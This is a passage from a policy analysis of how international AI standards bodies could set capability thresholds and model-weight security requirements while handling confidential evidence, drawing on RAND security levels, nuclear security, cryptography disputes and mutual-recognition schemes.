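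Anthropic has published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Much of the remaining evidence is confidential. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research skills and internal monitoring for signs that research is speeding up.

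### When a threshold shows who is close to it

Other delegations can infer something about what a country's companies have built from the wording it proposes for a capability threshold, as they can when it mentions a precaution. Precise wording reveals more. A delegate who proposes a detailed new level for models that can plan a cyberattack against a power grid seems to know which steps models can already complete and which they still fail.

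Progress charts can also reveal how capable a company's unreleased models are. Anthropic's December data included three such models, dating from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noticed them at once and reported, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic presumably accepted this disclosure, but a government that published similar data to justify a threshold might reveal the same thing about a company that had not agreed to it.

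A committee can reduce the problem by writing the full series of levels at the start, basing them on public accounts of possible attacks, and including levels that no model is thought to be near. A later vote to apply a level would still attract attention, but the level's wording would not point to any one country's discoveries. Descriptions written years ahead will be vague, however, and testers will have to work out later what they mean for real models. They could do this on a fixed date each year so that the timing of a change does not reveal a new discovery.

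### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Two governments can agree that a model is likely to cause one extra successful attack every ten years and still disagree about whether to allow it. One may place more value on the model's help with medical research, or have better defences. Similarly, countries already set different blood alcohol limits for drivers, though they measure blood alcohol by much the same methods. The limit is 0.08% in most American states, 0.05% in France and zero in the Czech Republic.

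An international standard could define levels of capability and how to test for them, while each country decides which duties begin at each level. A country could then accept another's test results without adopting its thresholds. It would also have less to explain, because a government can justify a threshold on political grounds but needs evidence to justify an estimate.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage this risk, but does not prescribe how far they must reduce it. The law therefore defines how severe an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, but lets each company decide what likelihood of that outcome is acceptable. The November recommendations would give part of this decision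 to the state, which would set baseline standards for all AI companies.

Anthropic used similar numbers for a different purpose in a draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The critics disagreed with Anthropic about how certain the government should be before it acts, so they could have accepted all of its risk estimates and still objected.

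Experts can never fully separate factual assessment from the government's decision about which risks are acceptable. When they have little data, they must decide how cautious to be, and an expert who reports only the upper end of a range makes part of the government's decision for it. Committees should therefore ask for the full range and the main assumptions, and keep words such as "unacceptable" out of the factual part.

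### Setting a threshold with fewer secrets

| Remedy | Confidential information it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or spending trigger | Little, since accounts and outside estimates give a fair idea | Misses a small company with a strong model |
| Ranges instead of exact figures | The band that each model falls into | Outsiders can often narrow the band |
| Scheduled revision | New evidence for each review | The number can be wrong between reviews |
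| Confidential submissions to experts | Compute and test scores for individual models | Other countries have to trust the result |

#### Company size and spending

Outsiders can estimate a company's size fairly well without its help. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A threshold of $1 billion a year would easily cover Anthropic now but would not have covered it in 2023.

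A trigger based on the cost of a single training run would work less well, because a fixed cost limit would go out of date even faster than a compute threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost about $13 million a year later and $1.6 million the year after that.

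Which companies a law covers also depends on how it combines its thresholds. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so a high-revenue company that never uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model is exempt from them. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the duties would apply to that company, but also to large businesses that train only modest models. A committee could exempt those whose models score poorly on a public benchmark.

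The technology investor David Sacks argues that the compute threshold of 10²⁵ in Anthropic's draft bill would eventually catch much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Size triggers also answer part of this objection, because a minimum company size would exempt those start-ups. But if a start-up can train a model as dangerous as last year's frontier models, a rule meant to catch that danger should probably apply to it, perhaps with less paperwork.

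#### Ranges

Developers could report only whether training each model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, or more. A committee could combine these reports with public benchmark scores to count how many capable models each threshold misses. Anthropic's statement was even less precise, since it named no models, but it still changed the argument over where to set the threshold.

Disclosing a range reveals more than it appears to. Within hours of backslashN's post, Nesov used the upper bound to lower a guess about the size of the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters (the learned numbers a model uses for each piece of text) to about 450 billion. The guess may be wrong, but a rival with better data could make a more accurate one. Reporting industry-wide totals would protect companies more, if enough of them took part.

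#### Scheduled revision

California's yearly review suits compute thresholds much better than the five-year cycle common at ISO and IEC. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would drop from 10²⁶ to about 1.3 × 10²² operations in five years, and the original threshold would no longer track that capability.

A standard could instead lower its compute threshold automatically by a fixed factor each year unless the committee votes to stop. This would avoid a long negotiation over each change, but if the factor overestimated efficiency gains, the standard would soon cover hundreds of harmless models. A safer approach would be to review the threshold yearly, and earlier if a model below it shows a dangerous ability that it was meant to catch. A test result would trigger the early review, so no company would have to reveal its training methods.

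#### Confidential submissions

The most informative option is for developers to send the compute and test scores of individual models to a small group of experts, who publish only what the committee needs. The group could calculate k for each developer, combine the values, and report one yearly efficiency gain with a range. For a capability threshold, it could handle threat models and unreleased results in the same way.

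METR's work with Anthropic offers a partial model. METR received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and it tries to mark where its published conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But neither arrangement covers several competitors at once, which setting a threshold would require.

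Competition law is less of an obstacle than companies may fear. Belfield argues that giving sensitive commercial information to governments should not raise antitrust concerns, but that exchanging it privately among a few competitors might. So the group should collect figures from each company separately and never share them with the others. Some laws already protect similar submissions. California's SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports and companies' assessments of the risks from internal use from public-records disclosure.

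Companies might still submit flattering or mistaken figures, so the group would need a way to check them, ideally one that proves how much compute a company used without revealing how it trained its models. Foreign delegates would also want to check the group's calculations. The group could first run its method on the LLaMA models, whose compute and scores are public, and publish every step. A Chinese institute could repeat that calculation exactly, then apply the method to confidential data from Chinese developers and compare the efficiency gain it finds with the group's.

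## Standards for protecting model weights

Thresholds often determine both how a developer must test a model and how well the developer must guard it. Guarding the weights matters because a thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back.

Most countries would gain if weights were harder to steal. Guest and Williams list security standards and protection against espionage among the practices that would probably reduce proliferation if developers adopted them, so rivals have a reason to discuss them. However, a government that hopes to steal a foreign model loses out when the model's owner improves its defences. Even that government wants to keep strong models away from criminals and protect the ones its own companies build.

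The committee's main problem is getting the evidence it needs to support its requirements. To judge whether a requirement is strict enough, delegates would want to know how developers protect their weights now and how attackers have got past similar defences. Companies and governments keep much of this secret, and some delegates may come from countries whose intelligence agencies would like to steal the weights.

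### Four levels of detail

A committee can avoid much of this problem by separating what it wants to know into levels of detail:

| Level | Example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No outsider can obtain a usable copy of the weights | Anyone |
| Class of attacker | A criminal group of ten professionals working for several months | Anyone, though governments keep the intelligence behind the choice |
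| Kind of control | Two people must approve any copying of the weights | Anyone, in most cases |
| Actual configuration | Who those people are, which products the company uses and which weaknesses it has not fixed | The company, its security reviewers and sometimes its regulator |

An international standard needs only the first three rows. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, already works this way. It lists 93 controls in an annex that anyone can buy. Each organisation records which ones it applies, and why, in a document it does not have to publish.

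Deciding how much to say about each kind of control takes the most judgement, because some controls stop working once a thief knows about them. A limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights works even if the thief knows about it. If the weights take up one terabyte and the outgoing connection carries one megabit per second, copying them all takes about three months. But if the standard published the trigger for an alarm on unusual downloads, a thief could stay just below it. The standard can therefore describe the speed limit in full, but for the alarm it should only require each company to choose a trigger and keep it secret.

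### RAND's five security levels

The usual way to classify attackers comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) defines five classes and a matching security level for each. A developer is at Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, if its defences would probably stop the third class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
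|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

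Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report co-written by the security company's chief executive. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, and recommended defences against each class. These estimates are expert judgements, and the public record of weight thefts is too limited to check them.

The levels specify a result, so two developers can reach SL3 with different defences, and neither has to publish its own. But the upper levels are hard to test. Testing directly whether a company has reached SL5 would take a thousand specialists several years, which is impractical, so reviewers have to judge it mostly from the design.

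A company should be careful about publishing the security level it has reached. If it announces that it has not yet met SL3, criminals learn that they have a good chance of stealing its model weights. It can instead publish the level it is aiming for and send the results of its security reviews to its regulator.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods and know-how used to improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and again proposes five levels of protection. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because someone can reveal an insight in a brief conversation or read it off a screen. This is also a risk in standards meetings, where a company's engineer may know many of its methods. RAND describes the new levels as a way to assess protection, not as a recommendation, so companies and governments still have to decide which level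 each secret needs.

### How laws and companies use the levels

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to adopting one of the RAND levels, because it requires companies to plan for a criminal group that closely matches the attacker in SL3. California's SB 53 does not set a level.

Other official texts focus on security controls rather than attackers. In January 2025, the British government published a voluntary code with 13 principles for the cybersecurity of AI, such as tracking assets and securing the supply chain. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that April. The code covers AI systems in general, so it does not say which attackers a frontier developer should be able to stop. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. Those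 agencies would help write the standards, so foreign developers may never see all the reasoning behind them.

Companies' own frameworks vary even more. METR quotes these descriptions in its comparison from December 2025:

| Company | How it describes the protection of weights |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Levels in line with RAND's: 2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, 4 for models that could automate it |
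| Anthropic | For its ASL-3 standard, a list of attackers that includes criminals, employees and state programmes using broad, untargeted methods |
| Microsoft | For high-risk models, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| G42 | Four levels of its own |
| Meta | For the most dangerous models, protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| Cohere | A list of controls, such as multifactor authentication |

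The numbered levels need a shared definition as much as the word "critical" does. G42's level 2 should make theft by even a state-sponsored group highly unlikely, but RAND's level 2 covers only attacks by a lone professional with a small budget. Meta's wording is also hard to audit against, because an auditor cannot easily dispute a company's view of what is commercially practicable.

Google DeepMind adds that the whole field must adopt level 4. A company that was alone in having such strong defences would achieve little if a thief could steal an equally capable model from a competitor. This is a good reason for an international standard, but only for models whose developers keep the weights private.

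### A public draft for the highest level

Even a standard for stopping the most capable states can be fairly detailed in public. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, released a first draft in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wrote the requirements as additions to NIST's public catalogue of security controls. Among other things, a developer would have to:

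- keep the weights in isolated enclaves, on a network with no outside connections
- physically limit how fast data can leave each enclave
- use two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites
- require two people to authorise critical operations

An attacker who reads the draft learns what kinds of defence to expect, but not which products a company bought or where it made mistakes. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, because the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

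Thiergart and colleagues also publish what they don't know, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest attackers. If the links can't be secured, developers may have to give up training their most sensitive models across several sites. Publishing this doubt reveals little, because the agencies that might attack such links probably have their own view of how secure the links are. It also invites outside experts to send evidence.

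The draft would be harder to use outside the United States because it relies on American rules for rooms that hold classified information, and some of its controls may need government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities. An American company might then reach SL5 with help that a French or South Korean one could not get. An international committee could instead agree on the intended result and let each government decide how to help its own developers.

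### How nuclear security divides the work

Nuclear security already has a similar arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes recommendations for protecting nuclear material and facilities. The recommendations sort material into categories, partly by how useful it would be for a bomb. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, for example, falls into the top category and needs the strictest protection.

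The IAEA leaves each state to assess the threat for itself and decide how many attackers a guard force must be able to stop. The state can then write a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a facility's operator must plan for, including their skills and equipment. The state gives operators the details they need but keeps those details from the public. In the United States, a public regulation describes well-trained attackers who may have help from an insider, while restricted documents contain the specifics.

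A committee on model weights could divide its work in the same way. It would publish the attacker classes and the kinds of control for each. Each government would then use its own intelligence to decide which class its developers must withstand, without having to explain its choice to a rival.

A government could secretly choose to plan for a weaker attacker to save its companies money. Foreign partners would see the common standard and wrongly assume that the protection was equal. RAND's security levels partly solve this, because a government can announce that it requires SL4 and keep only its reasons secret.

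The comparison with nuclear security fails in other ways. American nuclear operators don't have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, which is the military's job. At RAND's upper security levels, foreign states are the main concern, and some of them would help write the standard. An inventory can reveal that plutonium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Two kilograms of plutonium stays in the same security category from year to year, whereas a model may need much less protection once anyone can download an equally capable one.

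### What hidden reasons have cost in cryptography

A government will eventually ask a committee to accept a security requirement based on intelligence the government cannot share. Cryptographers have long dealt with such requests from the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps write American encryption standards.

#### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys that nobody can guess. In 2006 NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted and which also appeared in an ISO standard. It used two constants, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the generator's output. They could not show that anyone had done so, and NIST left the generator in place.

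In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden said the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

Hidden reasons can therefore conceal sabotage, even when respected standards bodies have approved the standard. However, a rule that two people must approve each copy of a model's weights contains no secret constant for its author to exploit. A requirement to buy a particular product would be a closer parallel, since the product could contain a backdoor.

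An AI security standard could also be weak because it omits a necessary control. A government that knew how to get around common defences might say nothing while the committee wrote a standard that failed to block the attack. Shumow and Ferguson found the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG by studying the published design, but delegates cannot find an unknown attack by reading a list of controls.

#### Simon and Speck

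The NSA published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, in 2013, and the United States proposed them to ISO. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the agency was promoting ciphers it knew how to break. Some delegates also complained that the agency had not properly explained its design choices. The NSA dropped the weaker versions and published more about the design, but in 2018 an ISO/IEC committee rejected the remaining versions. Another committee later included both ciphers in standards for radio tags.

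Nobody has publicly broken the full versions of either cipher. The episode shows that a sponsor with a bad record can lose the argument even when opponents have found no flaw, because sceptical members of a body that works by consensus don't have to prove their suspicion. The opponents may still have been right, since the NSA could know of an attack that nobody else has found.

ISO's members lost little by rejecting Simon and Speck, since they had other ciphers for small devices. A committee that rejected a strong control for model weights might not have an equally good substitute. It would also have less reason to be suspicious, because a company can add a new control to the ones it already trusts, whereas engineers usually choose one cipher in place of another. If the new control turns out to be useless, the old defences still work, unless the control gives an outsider access to the system.

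#### The unexplained seeds

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which computers use to sign messages and agree on keys. A public procedure turned an arbitrary number, called a seed, into part of each curve's definition. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

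In October 2026, an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves actually came from an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had started with the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program that reproduced the result.

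The clock times limit how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness by choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Two years contain only about 2²⁶ seconds. Even if the agency could also have picked any of the first 16 suitable curves for each second, it would have had about 2³⁰ options, a trillion times too few. But the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half.

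Valsorda writes that specialists had no serious concerns about the curves even before the discovery, but that speculation still harmed confidence in them. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) also describes how the doubt eroded trust. The missing explanation hid nothing sinister, but its absence did this damage for a quarter of a century, and one sentence in the original standard could have prevented it. A committee on AI security should record why it chose each number, even if it has to keep some of the reasons sealed for years.

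A sealed record would be less convincing than the seeds, however, because outsiders can't repeat an intelligence service's assessment of an attacker the way anyone can run Valsorda's program and get the same numbers. When a government releases its reasons, other countries still have to trust that they are complete.

### A warning without reasons

Knowing where the seeds came from did not settle whether elliptic curves were safe. On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics that should also resist quantum computers. The advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), mentioned that recent discoveries by AI companies affected some systems in use, but did not describe the discoveries.

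Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in one version of elliptic-curve cryptography.

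The advice has won support even though most people cannot see the reasons for it. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would be unlikely to do if they did not believe the warning.

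The proposed remedy also makes the advice easier to accept. NIST chose the new algorithms through an open competition in which researchers around the world attacked the candidates, so an organisation can examine the replacement without knowing what is wrong with the old system. Many organisations were already planning the change because of quantum computers, so if the warning turns out to be exaggerated, they will mostly have moved earlier than they needed to.

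Secrecy still makes the response less precise. The NSA called for immediate action, while the British centre saw no immediate threat. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had received a briefing but could not give details. He advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common system, was affected. If the flaw is confined to one version of elliptic-curve cryptography, some organisations may be replacing systems sooner than they need to.

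A government with secret evidence about weight theft could follow the same approach. If it learned that a foreign agency had been bribing individual administrators, it could propose requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights, and defend the rule with public arguments about insider threats without mentioning the bribes. Delegates could judge the rule on those arguments even if they distrusted the government. If the government wanted to ban one country's equipment because of secret evidence, the committee would have good reason to ask for more evidence, since the ban could also serve the government's commercial interests.

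Some warnings will be too urgent to wait for a committee. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one encryption algorithm with another quickly. A standard for model weights could require developers to be able to replace any major defence within a fixed time, and to rehearse doing so. They could then act on a government's confidential warning within days, while the committee took longer to decide whether to make the change permanent.

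## Choosing who receives the information and how much they see

The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, but told most other people only what to replace. Once a standards committee has graded a piece of evidence for harm and checked the law, it must likewise decide who receives the evidence and in how much detail. It should normally choose the smallest group and the least revealing form that still allow someone to write the rule or check that developers follow it.

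Each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If every government had a 2% chance per year of leaking a document, independently of the others, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 4% with two governments, 20% with 11, and 60% with 45. The 2% is invented, and in practice which governments are included matters more than how many. But a committee should assume that anything it sends to 45 delegations will eventually become public.

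### Three groupings of countries

Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. The paper rates each group on responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether others would accept its right to do so), and expertise (how much it knows about AI).

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits |
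|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Management, testing and safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management, such as incident response plans |
| The worldwide membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary and interfaces |

Fort assigns thresholds to the Seoul signatories because they have similar values and attitudes to risk. They are also the group most likely to be able to share the confidential evidence needed to set a threshold. Fort does not rate the groups on this ability. The second group's high score for expertise means less when this is considered, because its American and Chinese specialists can tell each other only a small part of what they know.

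The second group could be as small as the American institute and one Chinese counterpart, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Fort thinks China might be reluctant to join a forum made up mostly of US allies. Two institutes could also move faster, though they would probably meet in private, without companies, campaigners or other countries.

A committee could use two of the groups in turn for the draft rule about the simulated company network. The signatories' institutes would study the graph of success against computation and propose a minimum. SC 42's members would then read a summary of the evidence and vote on the text. This depends on the signatories trusting each other. Fort could assume that trust more easily in 2024 than a committee can now, after the White House briefly tried to keep new models from the British institute.

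### Leaving the newest problems to other bodies

Some of the work may not belong in a formal standards body. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months just to become comfortable with the process.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. One is that faster organisations could replace the standards bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO tried to write internet standards. But internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work together, whereas AI developers have less reason to agree on safety rules without outside pressure. Another is that the standards bodies could use their fast-track procedures more often, but these are still slow compared with AI development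 and involve less scrutiny.

They prefer a division of labour in which standards bodies would write general rules on well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems, and partners such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to test its models for cyberattack abilities, and an institute could supply the test tasks and update them as models improve. This would keep most sensitive material away from SC 42, because its members would vote only on the general rule.

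The weakness is that whoever writes the specification decides how demanding the rule is. If SC 42 requires "adequate" testing and a consortium of developers defines "adequate", the vote in SC 42 has little effect on how much testing is required. The interviewees already worried about corporate influence. Some large technology companies place experts on several countries' national committees, each of which has one vote. Other AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi also found that the AI safety institutes, which could balance the companies, seemed to have only weak links to the standards bodies.

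The interviews were about fairness in language models, so not all the findings apply here. Countries disagree about what fairness means, and one interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Countries disagree less about whether a model should help someone build a weapon. The finding about speed applies even more strongly, because dangerous abilities can appear between one model and the next.

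### Talks between the United States and China

The second of Fort's groupings now has a forum, though not yet one for standards. The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, although officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that week, both governments announced a standing dialogue, which was due to hold its next exchange by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

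In Shenzhen in November, President Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how their understanding on military decisions would work. Trump's position makes a global regulator unlikely, but it need not stop American delegates from working on a voluntary ISO standard, because a private organisation represents the United States at ISO.

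Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the talks are useful to Washington because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have a reason to listen more than they speak.

Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, polled 13 experts to find out which topics the US and China might still discuss productively. Seven had taken part in official US-China talks, and six worked on unofficial ones about AI safety. They rated twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The experts from the unofficial talks were more optimistic about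 almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

The sample is small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. The experts favour focusing on biological and nuclear risks because both governments fear terrorists, but test materials are hardest to share in these fields, which is a problem for anyone writing test standards. The two governments could still discuss which kinds of help a model should refuse to give, or how to screen its users, without exchanging test questions.

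Kimmel also warns about agreements that neither side can check. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. The promise did not last, partly because neither trusted the other to judge intent. A standard should therefore refer to things an outsider can observe, such as whether a developer ran a test before release.

### Accepting another country's tests

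Countries that trust each other could go further and rely on each other's test results. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes that governments agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and run joint exercises. They could then recognise each other's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. Microsoft would benefit, because developers that sell worldwide would otherwise face the same tests repeatedly. The company also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, which would add to its obligations.

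No group of governments has adopted these proposals. The main difficulty is showing that two countries' methods are equivalent when each country keeps part of its method secret. Other fields have found ways to handle this.

#### Security certificates for computer products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker writes down what the product should protect against, and a licensed laboratory tests whether it does. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Buyers can read the certificate and a short public report, but the detailed findings normally stay confidential.

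Evaluations have seven levels of scrutiny, and evaluators must examine source code from level 4 up. Since 2014, the roughly thirty countries in the recognition arrangement have generally accepted each other's certificates only up to level 2, or up to level 4 for products tested against requirements that the members wrote together. Above these limits, a country can insist on its own evaluation, although some European countries accept each other's higher certificates for products such as smart cards.

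An AI agreement could have a similar limit. Countries might accept each other's results on public, automatically scored tests but repeat any test that depends on secret biological questions. National certification bodies in the Common Criteria arrangement also review each other's work periodically, so a country can trust a foreign certificate without seeing the evidence behind it. This system would be harder to apply to AI models because each certificate covers a particular version of a product. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees noted that language models change so often that a certificate might soon lose its value.

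#### Inspection reports on medicine factories

Medicines regulators share much more detail, but with fewer recipients. Until 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed trade secrets from the inspection reports it sent to the EU. That year, the two sides signed a confidentiality commitment that let the FDA send full reports. The European authorities had to promise not to release the information and show that they had the legal power to protect it.

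The two sides also began to rely on each other's factory inspections. The FDA first assessed each EU country's inspectors separately, and did not approve the last country's until July 2019. Each side still decides for itself whether to allow a medicine on the market. Countries could similarly share AI test results but keep their own thresholds.

This model requires a regulator on each side with a legal duty of confidentiality. The American and British institutes might not qualify, just as they might not under the AI Act's rules on sharing information with foreign regulators.

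#### Hazardous biological data

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls access to data that scientists need but that could help an attacker. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They published their main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS.

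Anyone who wants the material must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. IBBIS reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they may use the material. The more hazardous files have stricter conditions, and IBBIS can relax those conditions if the danger passes.

A similar custodian could hold the restricted questions for a biological test, so institutes wouldn't each have to judge every foreign applicant. But a custodian can't take back knowledge once an approved user has read the files. It might also struggle to judge an application from a rival government's laboratory, because the scientist may be honest but unable to refuse an order to hand over the material.

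### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would keep most of a company's secrets inside its home country. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, checking whether each country has adopted the international standards in law and can enforce them. The country's own regulator would inspect the companies.

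Similar systems exist in aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, assesses how well countries prevent money laundering and publicly lists those with weak controls. For AI, countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop selling advanced chips to those jurisdictions. A country that lacked the staff to supervise its developers could ask the organisation to do it.

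The organisation would need to know much less than an international inspectorate. It could read a country's laws, interview its regulator and check how often that regulator had acted against companies, without learning how any model works. But a government could pass strict laws and then enforce them leniently against a national champion. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who observed that people would trust a lift less if the sign said the owner of the house had inspected it.

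Writing the standards would still require sensitive knowledge, such as how efficiently companies train their models. Trager and colleagues suggest three ways to limit this:

- Regulators could compare models' training compute with their test scores. This shows how efficient the best methods are without revealing what they are.
- The organisation could handle secrets as the IAEA handles national intelligence. After the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider such material, with nondisclosure agreements, penalties for leaks and private briefings for its director general and a few staff.
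- A country could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason for it. Trager and colleagues accept that this may persuade fewer people.

They expect leading countries to withhold some information anyway. A country could then run its own checks alongside the international ones, as the United States does for aviation safety.

The plan assumed that countries with advanced AI would soon license developers and hold them liable for harm. The United States has done this only in part, mostly through state laws on transparency. Its current federal framework is voluntary, and the text is not public. The United States, which has many of the leading developers, might therefore fail certification under the plan.

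### Showing less to each recipient

After a committee chooses who receives information, it can also limit how much they learn. The simplest methods need no special technology, but the most protective ones are only beginning to work on real models.

#### Summaries and ranges

An average over several unnamed models protects each of them, but repeated averages can undo this. Suppose an institute reports that five models succeeded in 40% of attempts on average, and a month later that six models averaged 45%. Anyone can work out the newcomer's score:

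6 × 45% − 5 × 40% = 70%

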